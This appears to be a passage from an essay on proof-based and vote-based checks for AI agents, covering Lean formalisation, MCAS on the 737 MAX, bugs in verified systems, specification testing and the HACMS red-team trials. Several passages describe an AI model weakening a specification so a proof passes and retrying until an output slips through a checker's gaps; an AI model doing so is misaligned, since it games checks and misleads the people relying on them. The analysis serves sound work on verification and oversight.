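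People have more to check in the classification of finite simple groups. Groups describe symmetry, and the classification lists the building blocks of all finite groups. About 100 mathematicians wrote the original proof, which runs to about 15,000 pages. Axiom's *Formalizing the Enormous Theorem* (2026) reports that the company's staff directed dozens of AI agents to write the proof in Lean, which took 24 days and 43.1 million lines.

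According to the final statement, every finite simple group is on a list that includes sixteen infinite families of "groups of Lie type" and 26 exceptional groups. If the definition of a family were too broad, the theorem would be weaker than the real one, and Lean would still accept its proof. So someone who knows the subject has to read the definitions in the statement, but not the 43 million lines.

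A team at Tsinghua University had already formalised part of the classification. 韩 (2026), in *AI写下近百万行代码，挑战核验规模庞大的数学证明工程* ("AI writes nearly a million lines of code, taking on the verification of an enormous proof"), reports that the longest chain of results, each depending on the one before, had 458 levels. If each level had a 99 percent chance of being correct, the whole chain would be free of errors only about 1 percent of the time. The team said that staying faithful to the original papers was one of its main difficulties, and its system passed doubtful points to people. Lean's public leaderboard for AI formalisation divides the work in a similar way, with careful review for new problem statements and software checks for solutions.

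The classification also shows how many errors had got past human reviewers. Axiom had to resolve 34 noteworthy departures from the published record, and it also found many misprints and other minor slips. The most serious departure concerned the Unbalanced Group Theorem, a key step. Cureton, Ilin and colleagues found a problem in a published argument for the theorem and used a different route in *The Classification of Finite Simple Groups, formalized in Lean*. The theorem itself is true, as Cook (2026) notes in *The Unbalanced Group Theorem*.

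So the classification survived errors that would be fatal under the *p*ⁿ calculation. Mathematicians choose what to prove partly because they have several reasons to believe it, so a theorem is often still true when its proof is wrong, but nothing similar protects against a wrong payment or a deleted file.

Mathematics also suits a proof gate unusually well in other ways. It needs no world model, and a failed attempt has no effect outside the computer, so agents can make any number of attempts. Most importantly, the specification can cover the whole goal. Lean's checks cover every possible error in the proof, which brings *c* close to 1.

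### A million moves without a proof

An AI system can complete a very long task without proofs. In *Solving a Million-Step LLM Task with Zero Errors*, Meyerson, Paolo and colleagues (2025) used voting to solve the Towers of Hanoi, a puzzle in which a player moves a stack of disks between three pegs, one disk at a time, without putting a larger disk on a smaller one. With 20 disks, the shortest solution takes 1,048,575 moves. Their system made every move correctly using GPT-4.1 mini, a small model that does not reason before answering.

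The system split the task as finely as possible, so each call to the model covered one move. The prompt contained only the strategy, the current position and the previous move. The system asked for each move several times and accepted an answer once it was three votes ahead of every other. It also discarded answers that were very long or in the wrong format, because these tended to come from confused reasoning.

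If each vote is right with probability *p*, there is only one competing wrong answer, and the winner needs a lead of *k* votes, the right answer wins with probability:

```
1 / (1 + ((1 − p) / p)^k)
```

With *p* at 0.99 and a lead of three, the vote picks a wrong answer about once in a million steps. The 1,000-step task then succeeds 99.9 percent of the time, compared with 90 percent for the gate that caught 99 percent of errors. Voting takes about three answers per step, while the gate takes barely more than one, but voting doesn't require anyone to write a specification or find a proof. The necessary lead grows slowly with the number of steps. At the same *p*, a lead of four is enough for a million-step task to succeed about 99 percent of the time.

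Voting works when the right answer is more common than any wrong one at every step, and when the system can tell whether two answers agree. Both conditions are easy to meet in the Towers of Hanoi. Meyerson and colleagues also gave the model the strategy for solving the puzzle, and they acknowledge that a short conventional program could have done the whole task. They chose the puzzle to test whether a model can carry out a plan reliably, and their result is much weaker evidence about tasks where the agent has to make the plan.

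Errors in the votes also have to be independent. In a trial on 10,000 random moves, Meyerson and colleagues ran the model twice and found no move that it got wrong both times. But in the full run, a few moves were much harder than the rest for no obvious reason, and one needed 18 rounds of voting. The first two votes were both wrong on more moves than chance would predict. Discarding long or badly formatted answers reduced these shared errors, but some moves remained hard.

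The method can fail if copies of the model tend to make the same mistake at even one step. Suppose that at one step of a 1,000-step task, the model gives the same wrong answer 60 percent of the time. With a required lead of three votes, the right answer wins that step only 23 percent of the time, so the whole task succeeds at most 23 percent of the time. Requiring a lead of ten lowers that to 2 percent, because more votes make the model's usual answer more likely to win. If the agent at PocketOS would usually have guessed that the volume belonged to staging, a vote among copies of it would have approved the deletion.

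A proof gate would stop a shared error as reliably as any other, as long as the specification rules it out. A proof does not help with occasional slips that no specification covers, such as misreading a client's name once in a hundred invoices, but voting does. A system that used both would remain exposed mainly to shared errors outside the specification. Using different models for the votes might reduce these errors, though the models may have learned some of the same mistakes.

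The value of voting also depends on how finely the system divides the task. Sinha and colleagues found that majority voting gave only marginal improvements when models added up many numbers in one go. Meyerson and colleagues took a vote after every move, before an error could affect the next one. They calculate that the cost of voting grows exponentially with the number of steps in each piece, because a model asked for a long sequence of steps will seldom produce the same correct sequence twice. Voting is therefore poorly suited to tasks that nobody can divide into small steps with clear answers, and proof gates often are too.

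### Which everyday steps can someone specify?

Sinha and colleagues give booking a flight as an example of a task with several steps. An agent has to check times, baggage rules and reviews, apply discounts, and then choose a flight. Most of these steps have a specification, but none needs a proof.

| Step | Can someone specify it? | Cheapest suitable check |
|---|---|---|
| The flight leaves after 9 a.m. and includes a checked bag | Yes | Compare with the airline's data |
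| The price includes the right discount | Yes | Recalculate it |
| The airline has good reviews | Partly, as a minimum rating | Look up the rating |
| The traveller would prefer this flight to the others | No | Ask the traveller |

Office work is similar. Software can check that an invoice adds up or that a meeting fits everyone's calendar, but no formal language can express that a summary is fair or that a reply will satisfy an angry customer. METR's tasks, the source of the best data on long tasks, are unrepresentative because, as Ord points out, software could score every one of them automatically.

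Proofs are useful for everyday steps where a rule has to hold for many possible cases. Permissions are the best example. According to Galois, automatic solvers run a billion times a day in the security controls for AWS's S3 storage service. Memory safety is another example, as with the 123 verified libraries.

Proofs can rule out some mistakes in tidying customer records, but not others. Suppose an agent merges duplicate entries in a database of 10,000 customers. A useful specification would require that every payment still belongs to exactly one customer and that the total of all balances stays the same. Software can check both after every merge, which would catch an agent that loses a payment. If the agent wrote a program to do the merging, a proof could show in advance that the program never loses a payment, whatever the records contain. But neither the check nor the proof would catch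 a merge of two different people called John Smith, because every payment would still have an owner and the total would be unchanged.

Even so, an incomplete check can be worth having, because most everyday tasks are much shorter than 1,000 steps. At 99 percent per step, a 50-step task succeeds 61 percent of the time. Adding checks that catch four out of five errors raises this to 90 percent, and simple rule checks may be enough to catch that many. For the merged John Smiths, the company could have the agent keep the original records so that someone can separate the two customers when one complains.

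## When the specification is wrong

A gap in a specification can do far more harm than treating two people named John Smith as one. Two Boeing 737 MAX airliners crashed less than five months apart, killing 346 people. In both crashes, a control program worked as designed. Neither AI nor formal proof was involved, but official investigators have published the designers' requirements and assumptions, so we can work out what a proof gate would have done.

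### One sensor and a nose-down command

The MAX has larger engines than earlier 737s. In some conditions they pushed the nose up when the aircraft was already flying at a high angle of attack, which is the angle between the wing and the oncoming air. Boeing added a program called MCAS (Maneuvering Characteristics Augmentation System) to push it back down. The NTSB's *Assumptions Used in the Safety Assessment Process*, published in September 2019 by the US agency that investigates transport accidents, describes the original version. In outline, it worked like this:

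```
if a pilot is flying manually, the flaps are up,
and the measured angle of attack is above a limit:
    tilt the stabiliser to push the nose down
    if the pilots trim against it and the reading stays high:
        wait 5 seconds, then push again
```

The stabiliser is the small horizontal wing at the tail, and pilots adjust (or trim) it with switches on the control wheel. According to the Indonesian investigators' final report, as quoted by AirInsight, an MCAS command could move the stabiliser by at most 2.5 degrees. The aircraft had an angle-of-attack sensor on each side, but MCAS relied on only one. Cranfield University's *Lion Air Flight 610* (2019) lists this reliance on one sensor among the nine contributing factors in the Indonesian report.

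On October 29, 2018, the left sensor on Lion Air flight 610 read about 20 degrees higher than the right one. After the crew retracted the flaps, MCAS pushed the nose down for 10 seconds. The pilots trimmed it back up, and about five seconds later MCAS pushed it down again. The crew lowered the flaps for almost two minutes, then retracted them, and MCAS activated more than 20 times in the next six minutes. The pilots didn't fully counter the last few activations, and the aircraft crashed into the Java Sea, killing all 189 people on board. A different crew had met the same fault on the aircraft's previous flight, but they eventually switched off the electric trim and landed safely.

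Shortly after take-off on March 10, 2019, the left sensor on Ethiopian Airlines flight 302 jumped to 74.5 degrees, 59.2 degrees above the right one. After two MCAS activations, the pilots apparently switched off the electric trim. But the stabiliser was still forcing the nose down, so they had to keep pulling on the control column to stay level. About half a minute before the crash, they seem to have switched the trim back on. MCAS pushed the nose down once more, and all 157 people on board died.

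### What Boeing assumed about pilots

Boeing told the NTSB that its safety assessment relied on assumptions it used for all its aircraft: pilots would readily recognise an unwanted command, could overcome it without exceptional skill or strength, would immediately trim away any extra force on the controls, and would follow the procedures they had memorised. According to the Los Angeles Times' *Boeing Max design and pilot failures blamed for Lion Air crash* (2019), the Indonesian investigators found that Boeing expected crews who didn't know MCAS existed to deal with a malfunction correctly within three seconds.

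The assumptions were consistent with guidance from the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), the US regulator, but Boeing had evidence against them. *The Design, Development & Certification of the Boeing 737 MAX* (2020) reports that in 2012 one of Boeing's test pilots took more than 10 seconds to respond in a simulator and found the result "catastrophic". The Democratic staff of the House Committee on Transportation and Infrastructure wrote the report after an 18-month investigation. Six internal Boeing documents repeated the simulator finding between 2015 and 2018, alongside a typical reaction time of about four seconds. The committee found no sign that anyone had told the FAA.

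Boeing's simulator tests also left out much of what the pilots would face. The testers moved the stabiliser as MCAS would have, but they didn't simulate a faulty sensor. On the real flights, the faulty sensor also triggered a stall warning that shakes the control column, and alerts that the airspeed and altitude readings disagreed. Boeing's engineers and test pilots discussed repeated activations, but judged them no worse than a single one. When accident investigators simulated repeated activations, the control column became too heavy to move after two that the pilot had not countered.

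### Would a proof gate have accepted MCAS?

The answer depends on the requirement and on the world model that goes with it:

| Requirement | World model | Likely result |
|---|---|---|
| When the reading is too high, MCAS pushes the nose down within its limit, and the pilots can interrupt it | None needed | Accepted |
| MCAS does not interfere with recovery from a dive | Pilots correct any unwanted command at once | Accepted |
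| MCAS does not interfere with recovery from a dive | A sensor can give any reading, and pilots may take more than 10 seconds | Rejected |

The first requirement describes the control law, and MCAS followed it on both flights. The other two rows use one of Boeing's own design requirements. The House Committee on Transportation and Infrastructure points out that MCAS violated this requirement in both accidents, along with another that ruled out any "objectionable interaction" with piloting the aircraft. A proof of conformity would therefore not necessarily have succeeded. But a proof needs a world model, and Boeing would presumably have built its assumptions about pilots into that model, in which case the proof probably would have succeeded.

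A stronger requirement would have failed MCAS without any assumption about reaction times:

*Whatever one faulty sensor reads, MCAS never moves the stabiliser further than the pilots can overcome by pulling on the control column.*

MCAS violates this because it limits each command but not their total. Suppose each activation moves the stabiliser 2.5 degrees and the pilots trim back 2 degrees each time. The stabiliser then moves a net half a degree per activation, so after ten activations it has moved 5 degrees, as far as two activations would move it if the pilots didn't respond. Someone attempting a proof would look for an invariant that limits the total, and there isn't one.

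A rule check would have worked just as well here. For instance, if MCAS had switched off whenever the two sensors differed by more than 10 degrees, it would have stayed off on both flights. The check compares two numbers and needs no proof, but it wouldn't help if both sensors failed in the same way.

The case for requiring a proof is that it forces designers to write down their assumptions. That might have helped with MCAS, because the chief project engineer who approved it told the committee that he hadn't known it relied on a single sensor. But in 2012 a Boeing engineer had already asked colleagues whether they should treat the failure as catastrophic, since not all pilots might recognise it quickly enough. Someone else at Boeing raised the possibility of repeated activation. Boeing answered both questions wrongly, and a formal specification could have contained the same wrong answers.

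Boeing wrongly expected pilots to respond quickly, so it rated an unwanted activation as "major", a category below "hazardous" and "catastrophic". According to the Indonesian report, as AirInsight quotes it, that rating meant Boeing didn't have to analyse the failure more rigorously. That analysis might have exposed the danger of using one sensor.

### Sixteen bugs in verified systems

MCAS never had a formal proof, so it can't show how well proved software works in practice. In *An Empirical Study on the Correctness of Formally Verified Distributed Systems*, Fonseca, Zhang and colleagues (2017) looked for bugs in IronFleet, Verdi and Chapar, three systems that did have proofs. In a distributed system, several computers keep copies of the same data. They exchange messages according to a set of rules, called a protocol, that keeps the copies consistent even when a computer crashes or a message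 is lost. These protocols are hard to program correctly.

The team read the code and documentation, listed the assumptions behind each proof, and tested whether they held. One of their tools imitated a faulty network and disk by duplicating messages, interrupting writes and producing spurious errors. When they found a bug in one system, they looked for it in the others. They found 16 bugs in all, and the developers had fixed or confirmed nearly all of them by the time the study came out.

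| Location | Bugs | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Unverified code linking the proved part to the network and disk | 11 | The system erased its old saved data before safely writing the new version, so a crash in between lost data |
| Verification tools | 3 | Interrupting the verifier could make it accept an incorrect program |
| Specifications | 2 | Nothing required the system to carry out each request only once |

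They searched for more than eight months and found no bugs in the protocols themselves, whereas they found many protocol bugs even in mature unverified systems. IronFleet, which had the fewest unverified parts, had no bugs in the linking code. So the proofs seem to have worked where they applied. However, one of the 11 bugs crashed a function generated from proved code, because the function ran out of memory, which the proof didn't cover.

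To show that the requirement in the last row was missing, Fonseca and colleagues changed seven lines of IronFleet to disable its protection against duplicate requests. The altered program still passed verification. A payment service built on it could have charged a customer twice. IronFleet's developers replied that they had known about the omission and that their definition of correctness didn't include this property. Even if they were right, a programmer who reads only that the system is "verified" could easily expect more than the proof covers.

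In the mailing-list post *Empirical Study on the Correctness of, Formally Verified Distributed Systems*, Jones (2017) objected to the study's comparison with unverified systems. Jones argued that a fair test would give each technique the same resources and see which produced the most reliable software. The study did not include such a test, and its three research prototypes are a small sample. It is better evidence about where bugs occur in verified software than about whether proofs are worth the effort.

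The same pattern has since appeared in AI-written software, as with the buffer overflow in the Lean runtime beneath the verified zlib library. Starting from a verified design without proving the code leaves even more room for error. *Finding bugs in Raft implementations*, by Antithesis, a company that sells software testing, describes bugs in programs that implement Raft, the protocol Verdi used. Raft has a formal specification, but a program that implements it can still be wrong if the person or language model writing it makes a wrong assumption.

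### Do most software accidents come from bad requirements?

Nancy Leveson, a safety engineer at MIT, has long argued that most serious accidents involving software come from flawed requirements, not from code that fails to meet its requirements. The requirements may omit a situation or rest on a false belief about the machine and its surroundings. If Leveson is right, proving that code meets its requirements would not prevent most of these accidents.

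MCAS fits this description closely. The bugs in the verified systems fit less well, because only two of the 16 were in specifications. Most of the others came from false assumptions about how networks, disks and memory behave, so they support the claim only if "requirements" includes such assumptions.

Accident investigations are also a biased sample. Aviation standards already require evidence that safety-critical code meets its requirements, which should remove many coding errors before an aircraft flies. Flawed requirements will then cause a larger share of the remaining accidents. In software that gets less scrutiny, coding errors probably matter more, as in the CrowdStrike outage. This suggests proof gates would add least in industries that already check code most carefully, and more in ordinary software.

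Even the MAX had an ordinary conformity error. Every aircraft was supposed to have an alert that appeared when its two angle-of-attack sensors disagreed. A software mistake made the alert work only on aircraft with an optional display, so it was inoperative on more than 80 percent of the fleet. Boeing tested the software in 2015 and missed the problem. An attempt to prove that the alert appears on every aircraft whenever the sensors disagree would have failed. The House Committee on Transportation and Infrastructure concluded that a working alert could have revealed the faulty sensor before Lion Air's fatal flight. But neither Boeing nor the FAA considered the alert safety-critical, so they might never have asked for a proof.

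### Does the world model have to be exact?

Andrew Dickson, a critic of provable safety, thinks wrong assumptions are more than an occasional lapse, because nobody can model the physical world well enough to prove strong guarantees about it. A proof is about symbols, so applying it to the world requires complete rules for how the relevant part of the world behaves and detailed measurements of its current state. Dickson argues that we have neither for the most serious AI threats.

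Dickson's main example is a proof that a DNA sequence cannot harm people, which Dickson argues would require simulating the sequence's effects on a human body for years. In 2022 researchers simulated one very simple cell, with two billion atoms, for 20 minutes of its life. A human body has about 36 trillion cells. Proofs are easier in engineering, but Dickson points out that the formal checks on the software of NASA's Perseverance Mars lander covered only faults inside the software, not whether the lander would reach the ground intact. Even a perfect proof about a machine's design doesn't establish that the actual machine matches the design. At best, Dickson expects guarantees about rough approximations over short periods.

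Nora Ammann, who wrote *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* with Dalrymple and others, replies that a model need only be cautious, not exact. It has to allow for everything that can happen, but it may also allow for things that can't. For example, a model might predict only that a temperature will stay below 50 degrees, which can be true, and enough to prove a machine safe, even if nobody can predict the actual temperature. Incomplete measurements then matter less, because the model can cover every starting state that fits them. Ammann adds that a monitor can switch to a fallback controller if events depart from the model, and that other approaches to AI safety also depend on assumptions about the world, which often go unstated.

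MCAS is a good test of both arguments, because its safety depended on a sensor and on people.

Ammann's reply works for the sensor. A cautious model allows one sensor to give any reading at any time. This covers a sensor miscalibrated by a repair shop, as happened before the Lion Air crash, as well as causes that nobody has thought of. The original MCAS fails under this model. A version that switches off when the sensors disagree by more than a small amount has a much better chance of passing, and it can still do its job when both sensors work.

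The pilots are harder to model. Boeing assumed they would respond quickly. In its tests, the typical response took four seconds, but one test pilot took more than ten. A cautious designer could assume 20 seconds, but some crew might take 30. If the model allows pilots to do anything, including diving into the sea, no airliner can be proved safe. So designers have to exclude some behaviour, and to do that they have to rely on evidence that may be poor. The committee quotes an aviation review panel that found no studies to support the FAA's guidance on reaction times.

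Dickson is right that caution also only helps with things that are in the model. Boeing could have assumed a much longer reaction time and still left out the shaking control column and the conflicting alerts, which may affect what pilots do as well as how fast they do it.

Designers can sometimes avoid the problem by changing the machine. If MCAS could never move the stabiliser further than the pilots can overcome with the column, the proof would no longer have to assume that they diagnose the fault within a few seconds. It would only have to assume that they pull back when the nose drops. The NTSB notes that industry experts generally believe aircraft systems should limit the consequences of human error. Omohundro made a similar argument in reply to Dickson, saying that engineers don't have to verify arbitrary systems because they can design ones that are easy to verify.

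Engineers can redesign aircraft, permission systems and power stations to make a proof easier, but nobody can do this with the human body. Dickson's objection is therefore much stronger against proofs about new pathogens than against proofs about machines.

### Testing a specification before trusting it

A wrong specification can make a valid proof worthless, so people need ways to find the error first. The Computing Community Consortium's *Beyond Code* (2026), the report of a workshop on AI and software, calls on computing researchers to rethink how they capture what users want. Lahiri's *Intent Formalization* (2026) illustrates the difficulty with the example of a request to remove duplicates from [1, 2, 3, 2, 4]. One reading keeps a single copy of each number and gives [1, 2, 3, 4]. Another removes every number that appears more than once and gives [1, 3, 4]. A formal specification can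 express either reading, but only the user knows which is right.

Lahiri, who works at Microsoft Research, recommends testing specifications on examples, which can be done before anyone has written the program. A good specification accepts the correct result for a given input and rejects wrong results. In the test for the earlier `find` function, searching [7, 8, 9] for 9 gives 2. Changing that answer to 0, 1 or 3 (which means "not found") produces three wrong results that the specification should reject.

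| Specification for `find` | Accepts 2? | Wrong answers rejected |
|---|---|---|
| Every read is in bounds | Yes | None |
| All three conditions on the result | Yes | 0, 1 and 3 |
| The same, without the condition that no earlier position holds the value | Yes | 0 and 1 |

The last specification looks reasonable, but a function that always reports "not found" would satisfy it. GPT-4 made nearly the same mistake when it wrote a specification for a program that finds the elements two lists have in common. The specification required everything in the result to appear in both lists, with no duplicates. Expert reviewers had labelled it "strong", but an empty list always satisfies it because it doesn't require the program to include the shared elements. Automated testing revealed the omission. Across the whole evaluation, it also found three specifications that reviewers had mislabelled and two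 that contained copying errors.

Fonseca and colleagues' tool tests a specification by damaging the program, for instance by disabling a statement, and then running the verifier again. If the damaged program still passes, the specification may be missing something. A developer could use this method to discover that IronFleet's specification ignored duplicate requests.

Another approach is to ask the user about specific cases. The TiCoder system generates several candidate programs, looks for inputs on which they disagree, and asks the user whether a particular result is right. In a study with 15 professional developers, the share of AI-written code they judged correctly rose from 40 to 84 percent. However, the study was small and used short benchmark problems.

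Language models can also write useful specifications on their own. On a collection of real bugs from large Java projects, the conditions they wrote caught one bug in eight, including some that an established tool had missed. A gate that relied on these conditions would still let most of the bugs through. Much of the evidence Lahiri presents comes from Lahiri's own research group. Lahiri acknowledges that most of it concerns small, self-contained functions, and that it is unclear what a specification should look like for some real software.

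Asking about specific cases might have helped with MCAS. If someone had asked Boeing's engineers whether MCAS should push the nose down when one sensor reads 74.5 degrees and the other 15.3, they would probably have said no. But Boeing would also have said that pilots would correct an unwanted command in time. These methods can uncover what people want, but not mistaken beliefs about the world such as this one.

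### When an AI system writes both the specification and the code

If the same AI system writes the specification and the code, a valid proof shows only that the two agree. Suppose a user asks for "remove duplicates" and wants every number that appears more than once to be removed entirely. The system instead writes a specification that requires one copy of each number, and a program that returns [1, 2, 3, 4]. The proof is valid and the gate accepts the program, but the user wanted [1, 3, 4].

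A proof gives less protection when the model makes the same mistakes in the code and the specification. Suppose the model misreads 5 percent of requests when it writes the code and 5 percent when it writes the specification. If these mistakes are independent, it misreads both in only one case in 400. When it misreads just one, the code and specification usually conflict and the proof fails, which alerts the user. If it always misreads the same requests in the same way, all the misread programs pass, and 5 percent of accepted programs are wrong. Lahiri doesn't report where real models fall between these extremes, but the shared errors in the voting experiments suggest that complete independence is unlikely. Having a different model write the specification without seeing the code should help. Forge instead derives its contracts from the code that Claude wrote.

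A model may also weaken the specification when it can't complete a proof. In the `find` example, deleting one condition lets a useless function be proved correct. A model can do this without trying to deceive anyone, because changing the specification is an obvious way to get rid of an error message. The simplest defence is to settle the specification before the model starts on the proof and check afterwards that it hasn't changed, as Anthropic did for Fermat's Last Theorem.

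The risk is smaller when the specification has a source outside the model. A general rule against crashes and memory errors leaves the model no chance to misread the user. Published standards help too. Lahiri describes 3DGen, a system in which AI agents translate the written standards for network data formats into a formal language. A verified compiler turns that into a program that reads the format. 3DGen has produced such programs for 20 formats. The code must match the specification, so any misunderstanding must be in the translation, which people can test against the standard.

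For most other software, a person has to review the specification. To give reviewers less to read, Lahiri suggests describing whole modules instead of single functions, because one well-chosen invariant can replace hundreds of smaller specifications. But reviewers can miss errors by reading alone, as with the empty list. The reviewers who approved that specification would probably have spotted the problem if someone had shown them two lists with elements in common and an empty result.

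## What changes when something searches for the gaps

An ordinary error gets past a proof gate only if the AI system produces a harmful output and that output happens to fall in a gap, where the specification or the world model fails to rule it out. Suppose 1 percent of outputs are harmful and 0.1 percent of those fall in a gap. Out of a million outputs, 10,000 are harmful and about 10 of those get through.

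An adversary submits only harmful outputs and tries again after each rejection. If each attempt independently has a chance *g* of falling in a gap, the chance that at least one of *n* attempts gets through is 1 − (1 − *g*)ⁿ. If *g* is 0.1 percent, an adversary who can make 1,000 attempts succeeds about 63 percent of the time, and one who can make 5,000 succeeds about 99 percent.

| Share of harmful outputs in a gap (*g*) | Errors that get through per million outputs | Adversary succeeds within 1,000 attempts | Adversary succeeds within 5,000 attempts |
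|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 100 | over 99.9% | over 99.9% |
| 0.1% | 10 | 63% | 99% |
| 0.01% | 1 | 10% | 39% |
| 0.001% | 0.1 | 1% | 5% |

Closing nine tenths of the gaps prevents nine tenths of ordinary accidents. But an adversary can offset that by making ten times as many attempts, which may take little effort if software generates them. One success may also be enough, because the adversary can reuse the gap until somebody closes it.

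Real attempts are not independent, which can help either side. Someone who reads the specification may need only one attempt. For example, anyone who studied IronFleet's specification could have seen that it allowed the system to carry out a request twice. But 1,000 variants of one bad idea may all break the same rule, so the gate would reject them all. The figures illustrate how error and attack differ, but they don't predict how long a particular gate would last.

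Security engineers have long distinguished random errors from those an opponent causes deliberately. Anderson and Needham's *Programming Satan's Computer* discusses the protocols that computers use to identify users. These involve only about two to five messages, yet people routinely find bugs in well-known ones years after publication, because a hostile opponent can alter the messages at will. The paper compares designing such protocols to programming a computer whose answers are subtly wrong at the worst possible moment. Schneier (2001), in *Foreword to Security Engineering by Ross Anderson*, contrasts this with "Murphy's computer", where the errors are random. The same check can encounter both kinds of error. For example, a package lookup catches names that a model has invented, but it stops catching a name once an attacker registers it.

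### A proof holds whoever wrote the program

Proofs still protect against attackers when the specification rules out the harm. A sound checker then makes *g* zero, so even a million attempts have no chance of success. If a proof establishes that a program never reads outside its own memory, that holds whether the program's author was careless or malicious.

The best-known practical test is the High-Assurance Cyber Military Systems programme (HACMS), run by DARPA, the US military's research agency. *The HACMS program* (Fisher, Launchbury and Richards, 2017) reports that at the start, a "Red Team" of professional hackers had six weeks with each vehicle, including its documentation and source code, and found serious vulnerabilities in all of them. They could connect to a small quadcopter in flight, shut out its operator and fly it themselves. According to DARPA's *HACMS*, they also reached the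 flight-control computer of Boeing's Unmanned Little Bird, a helicopter that Boeing's engineers had thought was immune to such attacks.

The programme's researchers then rewrote about 80,000 of the quadcopter's 100,000 lines of code. They proved that the new software had no memory errors and ignored any message that was malformed or came from someone without the right credentials. They also proved that every valid message reaching the quadcopter would eventually have its effect on the motors. The Red Team got another six weeks with the source code and failed to break in.

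For the next, harder test, the researchers added unverified software, a camera application running on Linux. They isolated it from the critical software with seL4, the verified microkernel, which divides a computer into partitions that cannot interfere with one another. This time the Red Team started with full administrator rights inside the Linux partition. They destroyed the camera application while the quadcopter was flying, but could not get out of the partition or disturb the flight. The Little Bird passed the same kind of test, and according to DARPA it passed again in flight with two pilots on board. Air & Space Forces Magazine reports that visitors to the hacker conference DEF CON could likewise take over the quadcopter's camera but not its flight controls.

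HACMS wasn't a controlled experiment, because nobody gave the Red Team an equally well-designed vehicle without proofs. The original quadcopter had no security, so some of the improvement must have come from adding credentials and partitions. A failed attack also doesn't show that no attack exists. Still, the Red Team knew everything about the software, chose its own attacks, and did damage only in the part that had no proof.

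The rules of the test also barred the Red Team from attacking the hardware or doing anything that required physical access, which left some of the gaps untested. The proof about messages covers only those that arrive, so it doesn't protect the quadcopter from someone who jams the radio link. An ordinary software error is unlikely to jam a radio, but an attacker can do it on purpose.

A proof gate therefore handles accidents more easily than attacks only where there are gaps. Random errors hit gaps too, but more slowly. Fisher and colleagues describe tests of CompCert, a compiler with a machine-checked proof of correctness. The computer scientist John Regehr built a tool that generates random C programs, and in 2011 reported that it had found 325 bugs in various compilers. The CompCert bugs were in a part that the proof did not cover and in the model of the hardware. After about six years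 of processor time, the tool had found none of the middle-stage bugs in CompCert that it found in every other compiler tested. Gaps can also cause deaths when nobody is searching for them, as flawed requirements did on the 737 MAX.

HACMS also included a verified monitor that overrides the other software if the aircraft is about to leave a permitted area, whether because of an attack or a bug. In the final demonstration, neither malware loaded by a maintenance worker nor malware preinstalled on a camera could make the Little Bird leave its zone. The monitor checks a rule, and the proof ensures that the rest of the software can't interfere with that check.

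### Do tests already deal with random error?

One could also argue that proofs matter more against attackers than against accidents. If errors are random, the inputs that cause failures should turn up about as often in realistic tests as in use, so a fault that never shows up in a long test will seldom show up in use. But an attacker can search for the one input in a billion that makes the software fail.

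In *No finite rulebook can certify every safe program*, Pérez-Acle (2026) generated 2.2 million small random programs, 1.6 percent of which performed a forbidden action at some point. Running each program for 128 steps caught every unsafe one, except possibly among a few programs whose status remained unresolved. But anyone who knows the length of the test can write a program that waits until step 129 to perform the forbidden action.

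Realistic software can contain such a trap by accident. Ladkin (2015), in *Some Practical Issues in Statistically Evaluating Critical Software*, describes critical software that enters a maintenance mode when it receives a particular combination of inputs. In that mode the software normally fails to do its main job. Records of ordinary use rarely contain the combination, so the software can look extremely reliable. An insider who knows the combination could keep the software out of action almost continually. As Ladkin stresses, test results are evidence of future reliability only if future inputs follow the same distribution as the tested ones, and an adversary has good reason to choose different inputs.

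So tests protect much less well against attackers than against errors. Whether they protect well enough against errors depends on how rare failures must be.

Suppose software fails at a constant average rate of *λ* times an hour. The chance that it runs for *t* hours without failing is e^(−*λt*), which falls to about 5 percent when *λt* is 3. To be 95 percent confident that the true rate is below *λ*, engineers therefore need about 3/*λ* hours without a failure, a rule Ladkin also gives. For a limit of one failure in a billion hours, they would need 3 billion failure-free hours, or about 340,000 years. Running 1,000 copies at once would still take 340 years. Repairing the software after a failure may introduce a new fault, so strictly the count has to start again.

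Airliner requirements limit catastrophic failures to one in a billion hours. Littlewood and Strigini (1993), in *Validation of Ultra-High Dependability for Software-based Systems*, point out that this isn't excessive, since a fleet of 1,000 aircraft flying for 30 years would still have about a 10 percent chance of at least one such failure.

The classic statement of the problem is *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software*, a 1993 paper by Butler and Finelli of NASA. They considered a test that runs until the system fails. If the system has a one-in-a-billion chance of failing on a ten-hour flight, the test takes 10 billion hours on average. That is more than a million years with one copy of the system, or 114 years with 10,000 copies running at once.

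Butler and Finelli also considered ways around this, such as having several teams write the same program separately and taking a vote among the versions, much as Meyerson and colleagues did with answers from a language model. If each of three versions fails on one input in a million, and the failures are independent, two or more will fail together only about three times in a trillion. But when Knight and Leveson tested 27 versions of a program on a million inputs, the versions failed together much more often than independence would predict. Measuring the true rate of shared failures in a very reliable system takes as long as testing a single very reliable program.

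Even faults that almost never appear can matter when enough machines run the software. Littlewood and Strigini cite data on some large systems in which about a third of the faults each caused an error only once in 5,000 years of running. Nobody would notice such a fault on a single machine, but it would cause about 20 errors a year across 100,000 machines. Fisher and colleagues note that at Amazon Web Services, events with a one-in-a-million chance happen every second.

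This answers the argument about testing, but only for software where a single failure is disastrous or the number of runs is enormous. By the same 3/*λ* rule, a company that wants to be confident that its agent fails on fewer than one task in 1,000 needs 3,000 tasks without a failure, which it might run in an afternoon. For invoices and flight bookings, tests can provide enough reliability, and a proof requirement needs some other justification.

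A proof doesn't establish a rate of one in a billion either, because its assumptions may be wrong. Ladkin gives an example. A developer who had taken care to avoid GPS assured assessors that a program did not depend on it. The assessors switched on a GPS jammer, and the program soon stopped working properly. A proof that relied on the developer's assurance would have rested on a false assumption.

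A proof reduces what people have to test. Engineers can measure how hard a car brakes on a wet road much more easily than try every sequence of inputs to its software. But no feasible test can show that an assumption fails less than once in a billion hours, so for the most demanding targets engineers still have to rely on judgment about the world model.

### Optimising against the checker without malice

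An AI system can also find gaps without anyone wanting harm. It only has to keep trying until something passes. The formula for retries from the section on long tasks gives the share of accepted outputs that are wrong, and it depends on how often the system gets the task right. Suppose the gate catches 99.9 percent of wrong outputs:

| Chance that an attempt is correct | Share of accepted outputs that are wrong |
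|---|---|
| 99% | 1 in 99,000 |
| 10% | about 1 in 110 |
| 0.1% | about half |
| 0 (the task is impossible) | all |

The gate is the same in every row. On an easy task, the system usually succeeds before it comes across a gap. On a very hard task, it is as likely to find a gap as a solution. If the task is impossible, perhaps because two requirements conflict, unlimited retries amount to a search for gaps.

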